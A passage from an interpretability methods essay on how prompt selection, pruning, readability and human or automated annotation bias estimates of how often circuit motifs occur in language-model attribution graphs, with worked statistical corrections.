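but a perfect count of the filtered sample gives 10%.

The filter also complicates comparisons between two models. It depends on each model's own confidence, so a stronger model, which is sure of more tokens, keeps a different set. A copying motif could then seem to become rarer as models improve simply because more of the copied tokens are predicted with over 80% confidence and filtered out. The selection ratio would differ between the two catalogues, so it would not cancel as it does when similar catalogues are compared. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the tokens without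 reference to either model and tracing the same ones in both.

Tracing only the prompts a model answers correctly can also distort a balanced design. Suppose a researcher writes equal numbers of prompts in two forms, and the model correctly answers 95% of one form and 60% of the other. The traced set is then 61% the easier form and 39% the harder one, which inflates the frequency of any motif specific to the easier form.

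### How much circuits vary between prompts

The choice of prompts would matter little if a model used one circuit for every prompt of a given type. Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, tested this on a standard task in which a prompt names two people and repeats one, and the model has to supply the other. For example, "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to" should continue with "Kelly". They made 3,000 prompts, 100 for each combination of 15 wordings and two name orders. For each prompt that a model answered correctly, they traced which earlier components sent the signals that made each attention head attend where it did.

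The researchers then treated every circuit as a set of connections, each labelled with the direction of its signal, and grouped circuits whose sets overlapped. All three models had more than one circuit for the task, and the prompts divided differently in each. In GPT-2 Small, the order of the names separated the circuits into two clear families. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size and design, the circuits varied with the wording and only slightly with the order. In Gemma-2 2B, order separated the circuits only weakly, and circuits for the same template differed from each other, on average, about as much as circuits across the whole dataset. The groups became much less distinct when the researchers compared only components or connections and ignored the signals, so the amount of variation depends on how detailed the comparison is.

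The two families in GPT-2 show how this affects a motif's frequency. When the missing name comes second, as Kelly does, four attention heads mark it as the second item of a pair, and a later head uses the mark to find it. When the missing name comes first, the model relies on more general cues about repeated structure. Franco and colleagues examined one representative circuit per family in detail. If the pattern holds throughout, the "second item" motif occurs in about half of their prompts because they put the missing name second in half of them. If they had put it second in 90% of the prompts, the frequency would be about 90%, with no change in the model.

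Circuits can also differ when the computation is the same. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) kept the task and format fixed and varied only how common the tokens were in the training text. The models had to continue a repeated sequence, such as answering "D" after seeing "A B C D" and later "A B C". The researchers found 75 circuits, one for each combination of five Pythia models, three draws of inputs and five frequency conditions (four frequency bands plus a control that sampled tokens in proportion to their frequency). An automatic procedure found each circuit by removing connections that made little difference to the output.

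The circuits for different bands looked different, and those for rare tokens were systematically larger. But connections found only in one band's circuit also helped on the other bands, and in every model except the smallest, a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Circuits from repeated draws within one band also differed from each other. Makou and colleagues conclude that the procedure picks one of several equivalent circuits, and that small differences in the input can change which one it picks. They checked that their tests could detect a real difference by training small models to follow two different rules depending on a cue, and the tests did distinguish the mechanisms in those models.

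This work did not examine features inside components, so it does not show directly that attribution graphs behave the same way. The risk is still plausible because pruning can keep one of two redundant nodes and drop the other for falling just below the threshold. If a motif is more frequent in the graphs of one group of prompts, researchers should check that suppressing it has a larger effect on those prompts before concluding that the model works differently. In the GPT-2 case, the copying head receives different input signals, which is some evidence of a real difference beyond the shape of the circuits.

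*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* measures how consistently components recur in circuits for the same task. For 1,000 examples of each of six tasks, in five models, the researchers took the top-scoring 10% of components as each example's circuit. They then calculated the share of each circuit made up of components that appeared in at least half of the examples. With attention heads and whole MLPs as the units, the median share was 88.6% under one scoring method and 78.4% under another. With individual neurons, it was 3.9% and 4.5%. For heads and MLPs under the first method, the average share fell to 60.8% when a component had to appear in 85% of examples, and to 38.5% when it had to appear in all of them. The researchers report preliminary evidence that circuits built from features, the units of attribution graphs, also fail to be both consistent within a task and specific to it.

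Components that recur often within one task may not be specific to that task. When the researchers disabled a task's circuit of heads and MLPs, accuracy on the task fell by only 0.7 percentage points more than when they disabled the circuits of other tasks, or 5.4 points more under the second scoring method. Someone who had traced only addition would have found the same components repeatedly and could have catalogued them as the addition motif. Including unrelated tasks in the sample exposes this mistake. The choice of method can matter even more than the choice of prompts. The circuits that the two scoring methods found for one task had an overlap of 0.23, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.56 for the first method's circuits for two different tasks.

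The results for probes fit a middle position. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, the graphs for one concept shared a core of features but differed at the periphery.

### Frequency in which population

Because circuits depend on prompts, a motif can have different frequencies in different populations of prompts, all of them correct for the same model. If a motif occurs in 60% of factual questions and 10% of other text, its frequency is 15% in training text where factual questions make up 10%, 30% in a chat service where they make up 40% of the traffic, and 60% in a benchmark of only factual questions.

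The right source of prompts depends on the question. Pretraining text suits questions about what the model learned to do to predict ordinary writing. It is a poor source for studying the "can't answer" circuit, because that circuit takes input from features for a dialogue between a user and an assistant, and few web pages contain one. User traffic suits questions about how often a mechanism affects a product's users. Companies rarely publish their traffic, so outsiders have to use public collections such as LMSYS Chat 1M, a set of conversations between people and chatbots that Ameisen and colleagues use to illustrate their features. The people in it may not resemble a company's customers.

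A benchmark is useful for comparing models because everyone can trace the same prompts, but its mix of tasks reflects the designers' choices. Showing that a mechanism exists doesn't require defining a population of prompts, so a safety researcher who wants to know whether a model has any mechanism for deceiving its users can trace whichever prompts seem most likely to reveal one.

The tools also work better on some populations of prompts than on others. Ameisen and colleagues trained the transcoder for their small model on pretraining data, the only data that model had seen, and the one for Claude 3.5 Haiku on a mixture of pretraining and fine-tuning data. A transcoder is likely to reconstruct text better when it resembles the training data. When they traced a malware request whose capitals and letters had been scrambled, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. If the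 intended population contains much text of this kind, a random sample of prompts is still the right start, but many of the graphs will be hard to read.

### Stratifying and weighting

Most graphs in a simple random sample come from common kinds of prompt. If factual questions make up 10% of the population, researchers who want to study them would get about 100 in a sample of 1,000. Stratified sampling avoids this by dividing the population into groups, called strata, and drawing a chosen number of prompts at random from each. Raw frequencies in the sample then no longer match those in the population, so each graph needs a weight.

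Suppose the sampling frame has 100,000 prompts, 10,000 of them factual questions, and the researchers trace 500 from each group. With the rates above, they find the motif in 300 factual graphs and 50 others. The raw frequency is 350 out of 1,000, or 35%, which is more than twice the true 15%. The standard correction is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which divides each observation by its probability of selection $\pi_i$:

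$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{sample}} \frac{m_i}{\pi_i}.$$

Each factual question had a 1 in 20 chance of selection, so each one selected represents 20 prompts. Every other prompt had a 1 in 180 chance, so each one selected represents 180. The estimated number of prompts with the motif is $300\times 20 + 50\times 180 = 15{,}000$, which is 15% of the frame.

The half-and-half design makes the overall estimate only slightly less precise. If all the graphs are readable, the 95% margin of error is about ±2.4 percentage points, against ±2.2 for a simple random sample of the same size. The margin for factual questions narrows from about ±9.6 points to ±4.3. Very unequal weights are riskier. If the researchers had traced 990 factual questions and only 10 other prompts, finding the motif in one more of those 10 would raise the overall estimate by 9 points.

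Weighting works only if the stratum sizes are right. If factual questions made up 20% of the population, the motif's frequency would be 20%, and the estimate of 15% would be too low. It therefore helps to publish the rate in each stratum as well as the total. A reader studying a different population can then reweight the 60% and 10% rates, assuming factual questions there resemble the ones in the sample.

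The same approach corrects the bias from the confidence filter if researchers treat each group of excluded tokens as a stratum and trace some tokens from each. In the hypothetical example with a true frequency of 31.5%, suppose they keep the 260 tokens that passed the filter and add 100 on which the model was confident and 100 on which its first choice was wrong. If they weight the groups by their shares, which they can measure with ordinary runs of the model and no graphs, the estimate centres on 31.5%, with a margin of about ±5 points.

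### Templates count for less than they seem

A thousand prompts made from 20 templates are not a thousand independent observations. Two prompts that differ only in the names may well use the same circuit, so the second graph adds little to the first. Survey statisticians know the same problem from interviewing many people in a few villages. With $m$ prompts per template, and a correlation $\rho$ between prompts from the same template in whether the motif is present, the variance of the estimated frequency grows by the design effect

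$$D = 1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

Dividing the number of prompts by $D$ gives the effective sample size, the number of independent prompts that would be equally informative. For 20 templates with 50 prompts each and a correlation of 0.5, $D$ is $1 + 49\times 0.5 = 25.5$, so the 1,000 prompts are as informative as about 39 independent ones. If the motif occurs in 30% of the graphs, the margin of error is about ±14 percentage points, but a calculation that ignores the templates gives ±3.

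| Templates | Prompts per template | Prompts in total | Effective sample, correlation 0.5 | Effective sample, correlation 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 39 | 169 |
| 20 | 500 | 10,000 | 40 | 196 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 182 | 526 |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 333 | 714 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Filling 20 templates with ten times as many names barely helps, because the effective sample cannot exceed the number of templates divided by the correlation between prompts that share a template. Adding new templates helps far more, and the only extra work is usually writing them. Franco and colleagues used 30 combinations of wording and order, with 100 prompts each. At a correlation of 0.5, their 3,000 prompts would be worth about 59 independent ones, and at 0.1 about 275. Many prompts per template are useful for comparing templates, which was the aim of their study, but a motif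 frequency from such a dataset would need the wider interval based on the effective sample.

The correlation between prompts from the same template differs between motifs and probably between models, as GPT-2's sensitivity to name order and Pythia's to wording suggest. Researchers should estimate it separately for each motif, which they can do from their own graphs if each template has at least two prompts. The same applies to corpus samples when several target tokens come from one document.

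The design effect also assumes that the templates are a random sample from some larger set, but a researcher usually makes them up. If all 20 ask the question in a single tidy sentence, the interval of ±14 points covers only the uncertainty about other tidy sentences. If the same person wrote hundreds more in that style, the interval would narrow but still wouldn't cover the other ways people write. One way around this is to draw real questions at random from a corpus or a chat collection and turn each into a template by replacing its names and numbers with slots. The variety of wording then comes from the population, and the researcher still controls what fills the slots.

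## Which graphs can be read

Many attempts to interpret an attribution graph fail. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they warn that the share is hard to quantify precisely. They don't report how many prompts they tried, how they chose them, or who decided what was satisfying and by what rule. If they tried 40 prompts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 14% to 40%. With 400 prompts, it runs from 21% to 29%. Neither interval would apply to ordinary text, because people who build a tool tend to try it on prompts that suit it.

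"Insight" is also a different standard from readability. An annotator may understand a graph but learn nothing new from it, for example when the model completes a common phrase. Such a graph is readable and belongs in a count of motifs, but a researcher looking for insight might have classed it as a failure. The readable share of a random sample could therefore be higher or lower than a quarter.

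A low share does no harm if the readable graphs resemble the rest, and whether they do depends on why the others are unreadable.

### What makes a graph unreadable

Some graphs omit the crucial step because they don't explain attention. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku in what year World War II ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. In the graph for the answer "B", a feature for tokens that follow "(b)" promotes the letter, but nothing explains how the model knew that 1945 was correct. They then found three features that are active on the correct options of multiple-choice questions. Interventions showed that these features play a crucial role, but the researchers could only guess how they direct the model's attention. They suspect that attention is crucial on a wide variety of prompts.

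Other graphs can't be read because they contain too many error nodes. The transcoder doesn't have a feature for every concept the model knows, so any part of the computation that involves a missing concept goes into error nodes, and annotators can't trace back beyond them. This probably affects rare subjects more than common ones. If the model finds the capital of an obscure province in the same two steps it uses to find the capital of the state containing Dallas, annotators may be able to read only the Dallas graph, because the transcoder has features for Texas and none for the province.

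Features can also be too specific. In feature absorption, a general feature develops exceptions because narrower features take over some of its cases. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a feature for US cities except New York and Los Angeles. An annotator looking for a "US city" step would find it in a graph about Dallas and miss it in a graph about New York. A larger transcoder leaves less in error nodes but seems to make this problem worse, since the features that promote "during" became less general as the transcoder grew.

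Finally, long prompts produce larger graphs, and some are too large to read. Annotating a graph fully by hand can take one to two hours, according to Patel and colleagues. For long prompts, Ameisen and colleagues can build only the most influential part of the graph, stopping at a set number of nodes and counting the unexplored ones as errors. Mechanisms that span a long conversation are therefore more likely to be left out before anyone reads the graph.

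Each of these causes affects some mechanisms more than others, so the unreadable graphs are not a random subset. Suppose two-step recall and copying each occur in 20% of graphs, with no overlap. If annotators can read 40% of the recall graphs, 5% of the copying graphs and 27% of the rest, they can read 25% of all graphs, which matches the estimate by Lindsey and colleagues. Recall then appears in 32% of the readable graphs and copying in 4%.

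### Completeness and replacement scores

Researchers can check part of this without reading anything, because two standard scores measure how much of a graph's influence comes from error nodes. The definitions in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026), a study of graphs for multi-turn conversations, are the plainest. The completeness score is the share of each node's inputs that comes from features or prompt tokens, as opposed to error nodes, averaged over all nodes with more weight for those that influence the output more. If $I_t$ is the influence of node $t$ on the output and $\epsilon_t$ is the share of its inputs that comes from error nodes,

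$$C = \frac{\sum_t I_t\,(1-\epsilon_t)}{\sum_t I_t}.$$

The replacement score $R$ is the share of the influence on the output that runs from the prompt's tokens entirely through features. The rest starts at error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues describe completeness as giving more partial credit than $R$.

Suppose every node in a chain gets 20% of its input from an error node. Completeness is 0.8 however long the chain is, but replacement is $0.8^L$ for $L$ steps, which gives 0.8 for one step, 0.51 for three and 0.33 for five. A mechanism with more steps therefore loses more of its explanation to errors, even if the transcoder is equally good at every step, and annotators are likely to find it harder to read.

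Real graphs show the same pattern. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which continues with "telephone", a graph built with a cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 on completeness and 0.61 on replacement. With per-layer transcoders, completeness was almost the same at 0.78, but replacement fell to 0.37. Paths also tend to be longer with per-layer transcoders. On another prompt, they averaged 3.7 steps, compared with 2.3 for the cross-layer transcoder.

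A team can test whether the read graphs differ from the unread ones by tracing a random sample and computing both scores on every unpruned graph before reading any. Suppose it traces 400 prompts and splits them at the median replacement score. Annotators read 80 of the 200 high-scoring graphs and find the motif in 48, and they read 20 of the 200 low-scoring graphs and find it in 6. The raw frequency among the read graphs is 54%. Weighting the two halves equally lowers it to 45%, the average of 60% and 30%. This still assumes that the unread graphs in each half resemble the read ones, but that is a weaker assumption than assuming it for the whole sample. The estimate for the low-scoring half has an uncertainty of about ±20 points because it comes from only 20 graphs.

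Similar scores for read and unread graphs would not prove that the two groups contain the same motifs. Both scores treat the model's attention as fixed, so a graph for copying a name from earlier in the text could score very well and still omit the reason the model copied that name. Other statistics help to compare the groups. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) classifies reasoning steps using statistics such as the number of nodes left after pruning, the density of the edges, the influence of error nodes and the shortest path from any input token to the output. The researchers hypothesise that a sparse, fragmented graph may indicate a computation that has gone wrong. If so, the graphs of a model's mistakes will look different from those of its correct answers and may be harder to read.

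A transcoder's average reconstruction error cannot replace scores on the graphs themselves. *Turn-Averaged SAEs* compared three sets of features on 300 held-out conversations of two, four and six turns. The set with the best completeness and replacement scores at every length was slightly worse than one of the others at reconstructing the model's state on individual tokens.

Researchers also have to decide how much of the graph to show an annotator. Pruning makes a graph easier to read but less complete, since the removed nodes count as errors. For the acronym prompt mentioned earlier, lowering the pruning threshold from 0.95 to the default of 0.8 cuts the graph from 236 nodes to 55 and its completeness from 0.87 to 0.70. If the middle step of a motif is among the 181 removed nodes, an annotator using the default will not see it. Ameisen and colleagues call their thresholds arbitrary and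 say they set them by hand to keep graphs manageable.

A motif that is absent from a pruned graph may be present in the full one. Patel and colleagues used a threshold of 0.4 for their capital-city questions, which leaves about 40 to 80 nodes, whereas their graphs at 0.7 have about 585 features. The one question whose pruned graph lacked the intermediate place may have had a feature for it that was pruned. An annotator can check by opening a larger version of every graph marked "absent". The first reading should use the same threshold for all graphs so that they are treated alike.

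### Planning in half of the poems

A motif can also be missing from a graph that looks readable. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active on the new-line token, before the second line began, and suppressing them changed how the line ended. The researchers had expected improvisation, with features for rhyme and meaning combining at the last moment to produce "rabbit".

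"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports planned-word features in only about half of the poems investigated. The study could not determine whether the model didn't plan in the other poems or the transcoder missed the plans. A missed plan would be inside an error node on the new-line token. Later studies of planning set explicit conditions for what counts as a plan, but a graph without the right features can't meet them, whether or not the model planned.

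Researchers can check the transcoder's coverage. Lindsey and colleagues found a "green" planning feature in a separate poem, and it is also active on the word "green" in many other contexts. For each poem without planned-word features, they could take the rhyme word the model went on to write and search the transcoder for a feature that is active on that word elsewhere. If one exists but was inactive on the new line, that is evidence against planning. If none exists, the graph could not have shown the plan.

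Annotators should record a motif as present, absent or unreadable, whereas most counts use only the first two. They should use "absent" only when the graph could have shown the motif but didn't. Suppose that out of 100 poems, 50 have planned-word features, 20 have an inactive transcoder feature for the rhyme word, and 30 are unreadable because the transcoder has no feature for that word. Counting only present and absent gives a frequency of 50%. With the third category, the frequency is between 50% and 80%, and the estimate is 71% if the unreadable poems resemble the others.

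The label "unreadable" has to refer to a particular motif, because a graph can be readable for one motif and not for another. For example, the graph for "Aunt Sally" can show that features for "Sally" promote the name in the output, but it can't show why the model attended to "Sally".

Finding another explanation for the output does not show that a motif is absent, because models often use several mechanisms at once. Lindsey and colleagues found a variety of pathways on almost every prompt they investigated. A poem in which the rhyme and the meaning clearly combine to produce the last word could also contain a plan. To mark a motif absent, an annotator needs evidence about the place where it would be, such as an inactive feature for the rhyme word and little influence from error nodes on the new line.

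The third outcome, "unreadable", also lets annotators discard inconvenient cases. Someone who expects planning could mark a poem unreadable whenever the plan fails to appear, which would push the estimated frequency of planning towards 100%. To prevent this, a second person who doesn't know which motif is under study could decide whether each graph is readable, using the scores and the transcoder's coverage.

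### Annotators and their judgement

Annotators can often group features in several reasonable ways. Ameisen and colleagues group them by similar contexts, similar effects on the output or similar connections, depending on which facet matters for their claim about the mechanism. In their Michael Jordan graph, the supernode for Jordan and other celebrities includes a feature that is more active on the word "synergy" than on "Michael Jordan". They include such features when the features share a facet relevant to the prompt, but another annotator could reasonably leave them out. Ameisen and colleagues did not try to measure how coherent the groups are, and left readers to check.

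Annotators also leave out what they find obvious. Features that detect a mathematical prompt, or that promote numbers in general, appear in many addition graphs, and Ameisen and colleagues often omit such features from their diagrams on purpose. Lindsey and colleagues call these circuits "boring" but say they are essential to the model's function. A catalogue based on published diagrams would make them look rare, even if most graphs contain them.

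Some labels are wrong. For addition, researchers can plot a feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 to see exactly what it does. Ameisen and colleagues used these plots to check labels they had based on examples of text, and found numerous mistakes. For example, they had labelled a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 as a feature for sums ending in 5. This mistake would make a step that looks up a sum appear to represent the result, which is a different role and so a different motif. They expect the problem to be worse for subjects such as refusals, where no complete plot is possible.

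The annotator's expectations may also affect the result. Someone who reads "the capital of the state containing Dallas" and sees the answer "Austin" knows to look for Texas as the intermediate step, and may accept a vague feature about the American South as evidence of it. Choosing the labels before the experiments, as Lindsey and colleagues did, stops the results from influencing the labels but doesn't hide the prompt from the annotator. Full blinding is difficult because the graph contains the prompt's tokens. As a partial solution, one person could label the features from their activating examples alone, and another could apply the motif's definition to those labels.

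Double annotation measures how much a verdict depends on the annotator. Raw agreement can mislead when a motif is common. If two annotators each mark a motif as present in 90% of graphs, they would agree on 82% of them by chance ($0.9\times 0.9 + 0.1\times 0.1$). Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. If they agree on 84%, kappa is $(0.84 - 0.82)/(1 - 0.82)$, or 0.11, so their verdicts are barely related. Two annotators who expect the same answer can make the same mistake, so even high agreement doesn't prove that they are right.

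### Automated annotators

Software makes it possible to read large samples. In Patel and colleagues' pipeline, the language model GPT-5 mini writes a short description of each feature from example texts, groups the 50 most influential features, assigns the rest in batches and then tidies up the groups. The pipeline costs about 5 cents for a heavily pruned capital-city graph and about 60 cents for one with 585 features.

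In their 100 capital-city questions, the researchers counted the intermediate step as found if the expected state or country matched the name of a group, and they removed false matches by hand. The software found 97 of the 99 steps present, a sensitivity (the share of real cases detected) of 98%, with a 95% interval of about 93% to 99%.

The test can't measure specificity, the share of graphs without the motif that the software correctly marks as lacking it, because only one of the 100 graphs lacked the step. Measuring it would require prompts that give the model no reason to look up a state, such as "Dallas is famous for its". Texas features may well be active there just because the prompt mentions Dallas. Since the software matches groups only by name, it would then report two-step recall where there is none.

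Sensitivity can also be close to zero. Patel and colleagues ran the same software on about 200 addition prompts. A language model classified the resulting 1,885 supernodes and judged that only 12 named an arithmetic mechanism. Earlier work on other models had found two parallel pathways for addition, one for the last digit and one for the rough size of the sum. If the model uses both pathways on all of these prompts, the software detected them in at most 6% of the graphs.

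The usual scores for checking such annotations did not reveal this. Patel and colleagues asked a language model to pick out the feature that belongs to a given supernode from ten candidates, and it succeeded 87% of the time on addition graphs. On a set of 15 graphs that people had annotated, it succeeded 67% of the time with the human groups and 93% with the software's. These scores measure how well a group's features fit its description, and a group labelled "digit tokens" can fit its description perfectly without explaining how the model adds.

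The software creates further blind spots by banning groups for punctuation and for grammatical patterns, such as features that promote the word "is". Its final pass dissolves any such groups that remain. The ban is reasonable for most prompts, but three of the 15 human-annotated graphs are for prompts such as "The keys on the cabinet", where the whole task is to choose between "is" and "are". The instructions make an exception for a word central to the prompt's reasoning, so the outcome depends on how the language model interprets two conflicting rules.

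A motif that involves punctuation could go uncounted even if its features survive. A "rabbit" feature that is active on a new line could still be placed in a group about rabbits, because the software names features that are active on structural words or punctuation after the content they lead up to. But the software ignores each feature's position in the prompt, so the groups would not show that the plan was on the new line. Lindsey and colleagues list the storage of information on new lines and punctuation among their common patterns, but a count based on these groups would rarely or never include it.

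The result also depends on the units in the graph. When Patel and colleagues repeated the Capitals test with raw neurons instead of transcoder features, the software grouped only 22% of the neurons, compared with 60% of the features. For the question about the state containing Burlington, the Vermont supernode appeared in the transcoder graph but not in the neuron graph.

*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) groups features by fixed rules, so a researcher can trace every assignment to a rule. The method measures each feature's activity on a handful of short test prompts about the same concepts and uses thresholds to decide the feature's role. On the Dallas prompt in Gemma-2-2B, it placed 458 features in eight supernodes, with a completeness score of 0.83 and a replacement score of 0.53. A human annotation of the same prompt placed 21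 features in five supernodes, with scores of 0.70 and 0.30. A motif that requires one of the additional roles could appear in the first annotation but not the second.

The automatic and human supernodes performed almost equally well in an experiment on the model. Birardi and Paulo suppressed the features for another state and amplified those for Dallas, Texas and Austin, to see whether the model's answer changed to Austin. It did for 40 of 49 states with the automatic supernodes and for 38 with the human ones, but never with random features. The human annotation supplied only the Dallas side of each swap, because nobody had annotated the other 49 graphs by hand. Both groupings captured features that affect the model's answer, but this doesn't establish which roles a count should include.

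Success also varied across subjects. The swaps worked for 73% of pairs with each state in turn as the target, compared with 78% for book authors, 42% for company founders and 19% for painters. These are not error rates for the annotation, because a swap can fail even when the grouping is right, for example if the target answer was unlikely from the start. But they suggest that a reliability figure from capital cities should not be applied to other subjects without a new test.

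In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared one expert's descriptions of eight supernodes in the Dallas graph with a language model's. They scored each description by how well another model could use it to predict the supernode's behaviour, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. For the tokens that activate a supernode, the expert averaged 0.78 and the language model 0.77. For its effects on the output, the expert averaged 0.65 and the language model 0.81. The comparison is biased towards the language model, because the researchers kept the best of 20 descriptions it had written, as judged by the same score.

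It also starts from supernodes that people had selected. Arora and colleagues let software form the groups but set the number of groups by hand, at 64 for the capital-city questions and 20 for a study of harmful medical advice. One of the 64 groups is labelled "Dallas Texas". If no other group separates the city from the state, a rule that looks for a step from Dallas to Texas will find nothing, and a different number of groups could reverse the result.

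### Correcting for annotator error

If researchers know how often an annotator is wrong, they can correct the frequency. Let $p$ be the true share of graphs with the motif, $Se$ the annotator's sensitivity and $Sp$ the specificity. The annotator reports the motif in a share

$$q = Se\times p + (1-Sp)(1-p)$$

of the graphs, where the first term counts real cases and the second counts false alarms. Solving for $p$ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

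$$p = \frac{q + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}.$$

Suppose an annotator finds a motif in 30% of graphs and has a sensitivity of 0.7. The true frequency depends heavily on the specificity.

| Specificity | False alarms among graphs without the motif | Corrected frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | None | 43% |
| 0.9 | 1 in 10 | 33% |
| 0.8 | 1 in 5 | 20% |
| 0.7 | 3 in 10 | 0% |

For rare motifs, specificity matters more than sensitivity. If a motif occurs in 2% of graphs, an annotator with a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.9 will report it in about 11% of graphs, and about seven of every eight reports will be false. Tests like the Capitals one, where nearly every prompt has the motif, don't measure specificity.

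Researchers can estimate both error rates by having experts examine a random subset of the graphs much more thoroughly, with larger graphs, interventions and a check of the transcoder's coverage. The size of this subset limits the precision of the result. If it includes 50 graphs without the motif and the annotator is right about 45 of them, the estimated specificity is 0.9, with a 95% interval of about 0.82 to 0.98. If the annotator reports the motif in 30% of the original sample and the sensitivity is 0.7, the corrected frequency could then be anywhere from 23% to 41%, however large the original sample is.

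The formula can also return a negative number. A reading of 15% with a specificity of 0.8 gives an estimated frequency of −10%, because false alarms alone should have produced a reading of 20%. The usual explanations are chance or a specificity measured on different prompts from those in the sample. The second is a danger here because the same software performed very differently on capital cities and on addition. Researchers can measure the error rates separately for each type of prompt and correct each frequency before combining the results.

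The correction applies only to graphs that the annotator could read. If a quarter of a random sample is readable and the motif's corrected frequency in those graphs is 33%, its frequency in the whole sample could be anywhere from 8% to 83%, depending on how many of the unreadable graphs contain it.

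## Which graphs are shown, shared and reused

After annotators have read a set of graphs, people choose which ones to show others. Authors put a few in a paper, users post others on a public website, and later researchers often reuse a prompt because they know it works. These choices set the showing ratio $w_1/w_0$ in the selection formula and tend to favour motifs that people already know.

### From Wikipedia to two graphs

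Patel and colleagues describe their Wikipedia search in enough detail for a reader to follow each step. They wanted to test whether software could pick out the few graphs worth a researcher's time from a large set. They collected articles by searching for topics in six broad categories, such as the French Revolution, jazz and neuroscience, then added random pages until they had enough. They took at most five prompts from each article. Half of the prompts are the first 8 to 15 words of a sentence, and the other half also include the sentence before it.

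A position in an article had to pass four filters. Gemma-2-2B's top prediction had to match the actual next word, and its probability could be at most 0.8. The next word could not be a stop word such as "the", a punctuation mark or a short fragment of a word, and the prompt could not end on a word that forces a grammatical word to come next. Only a few percent of positions passed. The first two filters, which closely resemble those of Ameisen and colleagues, remove most copying and every wrong prediction. The other two remove places where the model only has to complete a grammatical pattern. The remaining prompts are ones like "The Cold War also saw a nuclear arms race between the two", which continues with "superpowers".

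The pipeline annotated 1,000 graphs, at a cost of about $50 if each cost as much as a capital-city graph. By hand, at one to two hours per graph, this would have taken one person six months to a year. Another language model, GPT-5.4, scored how interesting each annotated graph was, and the researchers used the scores to choose ten for manual review. They found two of these interesting. One was for the highway prompt with the river features, and the other was for "Internationally, La Maison en Petits Cubes won the Academy Award for Best", which continues with "Animated". The most likely continuations were all award categories, each with its own supernode, which suggests that the model promotes several answers in parallel.

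The share of graphs that "show something interesting" depends on the denominator.

| Denominator | Number | Share found interesting |
|---|---|---|
| Graphs reviewed by hand | 10 | 20% |
| Graphs annotated | 1,000 | 0.2% |
| Positions considered, if 5% passed the filters | 20,000 | 0.01% |
| Positions considered, if 2% passed the filters | 50,000 | 0.004% |

None of these figures is the frequency of interesting graphs. The 20% would be a fair estimate for the 1,000 graphs only if GPT-5.4's choice of ten was no better than random, and even then the 95% interval would run from about 3% to 56%. The 0.2% would be correct only if GPT-5.4 missed no interesting graphs. Nobody reviewed the other 990, so the true share could be anywhere from 0.2% to 99.2%. The last two rows also count every excluded position as uninteresting, although nobody traced them.

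Patel and colleagues offer the search only as a proof of concept. It worked for finding leads, since two of the ten graphs were promising and there was little to read. The risk is that someone later cites those two graphs as evidence that planning or parallel computation is common in ordinary text.

### What the scorer counts as interesting

GPT-5.4 scored each graph from 1 to 10 on each of five criteria: a hidden intermediate concept or a chain of reasoning steps; parallel or competing computations; concepts more abstract than the words in the prompt; a mechanism that a knowledgeable person would not have predicted; and any other notable structure.

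The instructions illustrate most of these with findings from Anthropic's case studies of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The example of a hidden concept is the implicit "Texas" between Dallas and Austin. The examples of parallel computation are the two pathways for addition and the planning of several candidate words. The example of abstraction is the use of features that don't depend on the prompt's language, and the example of an unexpected mechanism is written reasoning that doesn't match what the model did internally.

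The search therefore favours motifs already in the catalogue. A graph that resembles a famous case can score well in several ways, while one with an unfamiliar pattern depends mostly on the last two scores. Patel and colleagues' two graphs closely fit the first two descriptions. The river features could be a hidden concept, and the award categories are competing candidates. But these may also have been the two best graphs in the collection, and two graphs are too few to tell which explanation is right.

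Suppose a familiar motif and an unfamiliar one each occur in 50 of the 1,000 graphs. If the scorer passes 10% of the graphs with the familiar motif and 1% of those with the unfamiliar one, reviewers will see about five examples of the familiar motif and have about a 60% chance (0.99^50) of seeing none of the unfamiliar one. If the familiar motif then appears in another paper, it is more likely to be included in the next set of scoring instructions. After a few rounds, the familiar motif could have many published examples and the unfamiliar one none, although both are equally common.

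Removing the examples from the instructions might not be enough, because a recent language model has probably read about the same case studies during training. Trying it would still take little work, because the annotations already exist. Researchers could score the graphs again without the examples and check how many of the top ten change.

The scorer also isn't given the graph's edges. Its input form has fields for the prompt, the model's answer and confidence, the names of the supernodes and some feature descriptions. The scorer is supposed to reward "a genuine chain" of concepts, but it has to infer the chain from the names. If the "Texas" features were active on the Dallas prompt but contributed nothing to "Austin", the list of supernodes could be the same as if they had contributed.

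### Case studies as existence proofs

Lindsey and colleagues chose their Haiku case studies by hand and describe them as "undoubtedly a biased sample". They present the cases as existence proofs. They suspect that similar mechanisms operate elsewhere but say they can't guarantee it.

They also defend this approach. They leave systematic evaluation to the companion paper and argue that qualitative investigation is the best test of a method, just as the best test of a microscope is what people discover with it. In their view, interpretability researchers are still looking for the right concepts, and descriptive work has led to many conceptual breakthroughs in biology. They also wanted to avoid deciding in advance what kinds of mechanism to look for, because they expect that hypotheses will often be harder to come up with than to test.

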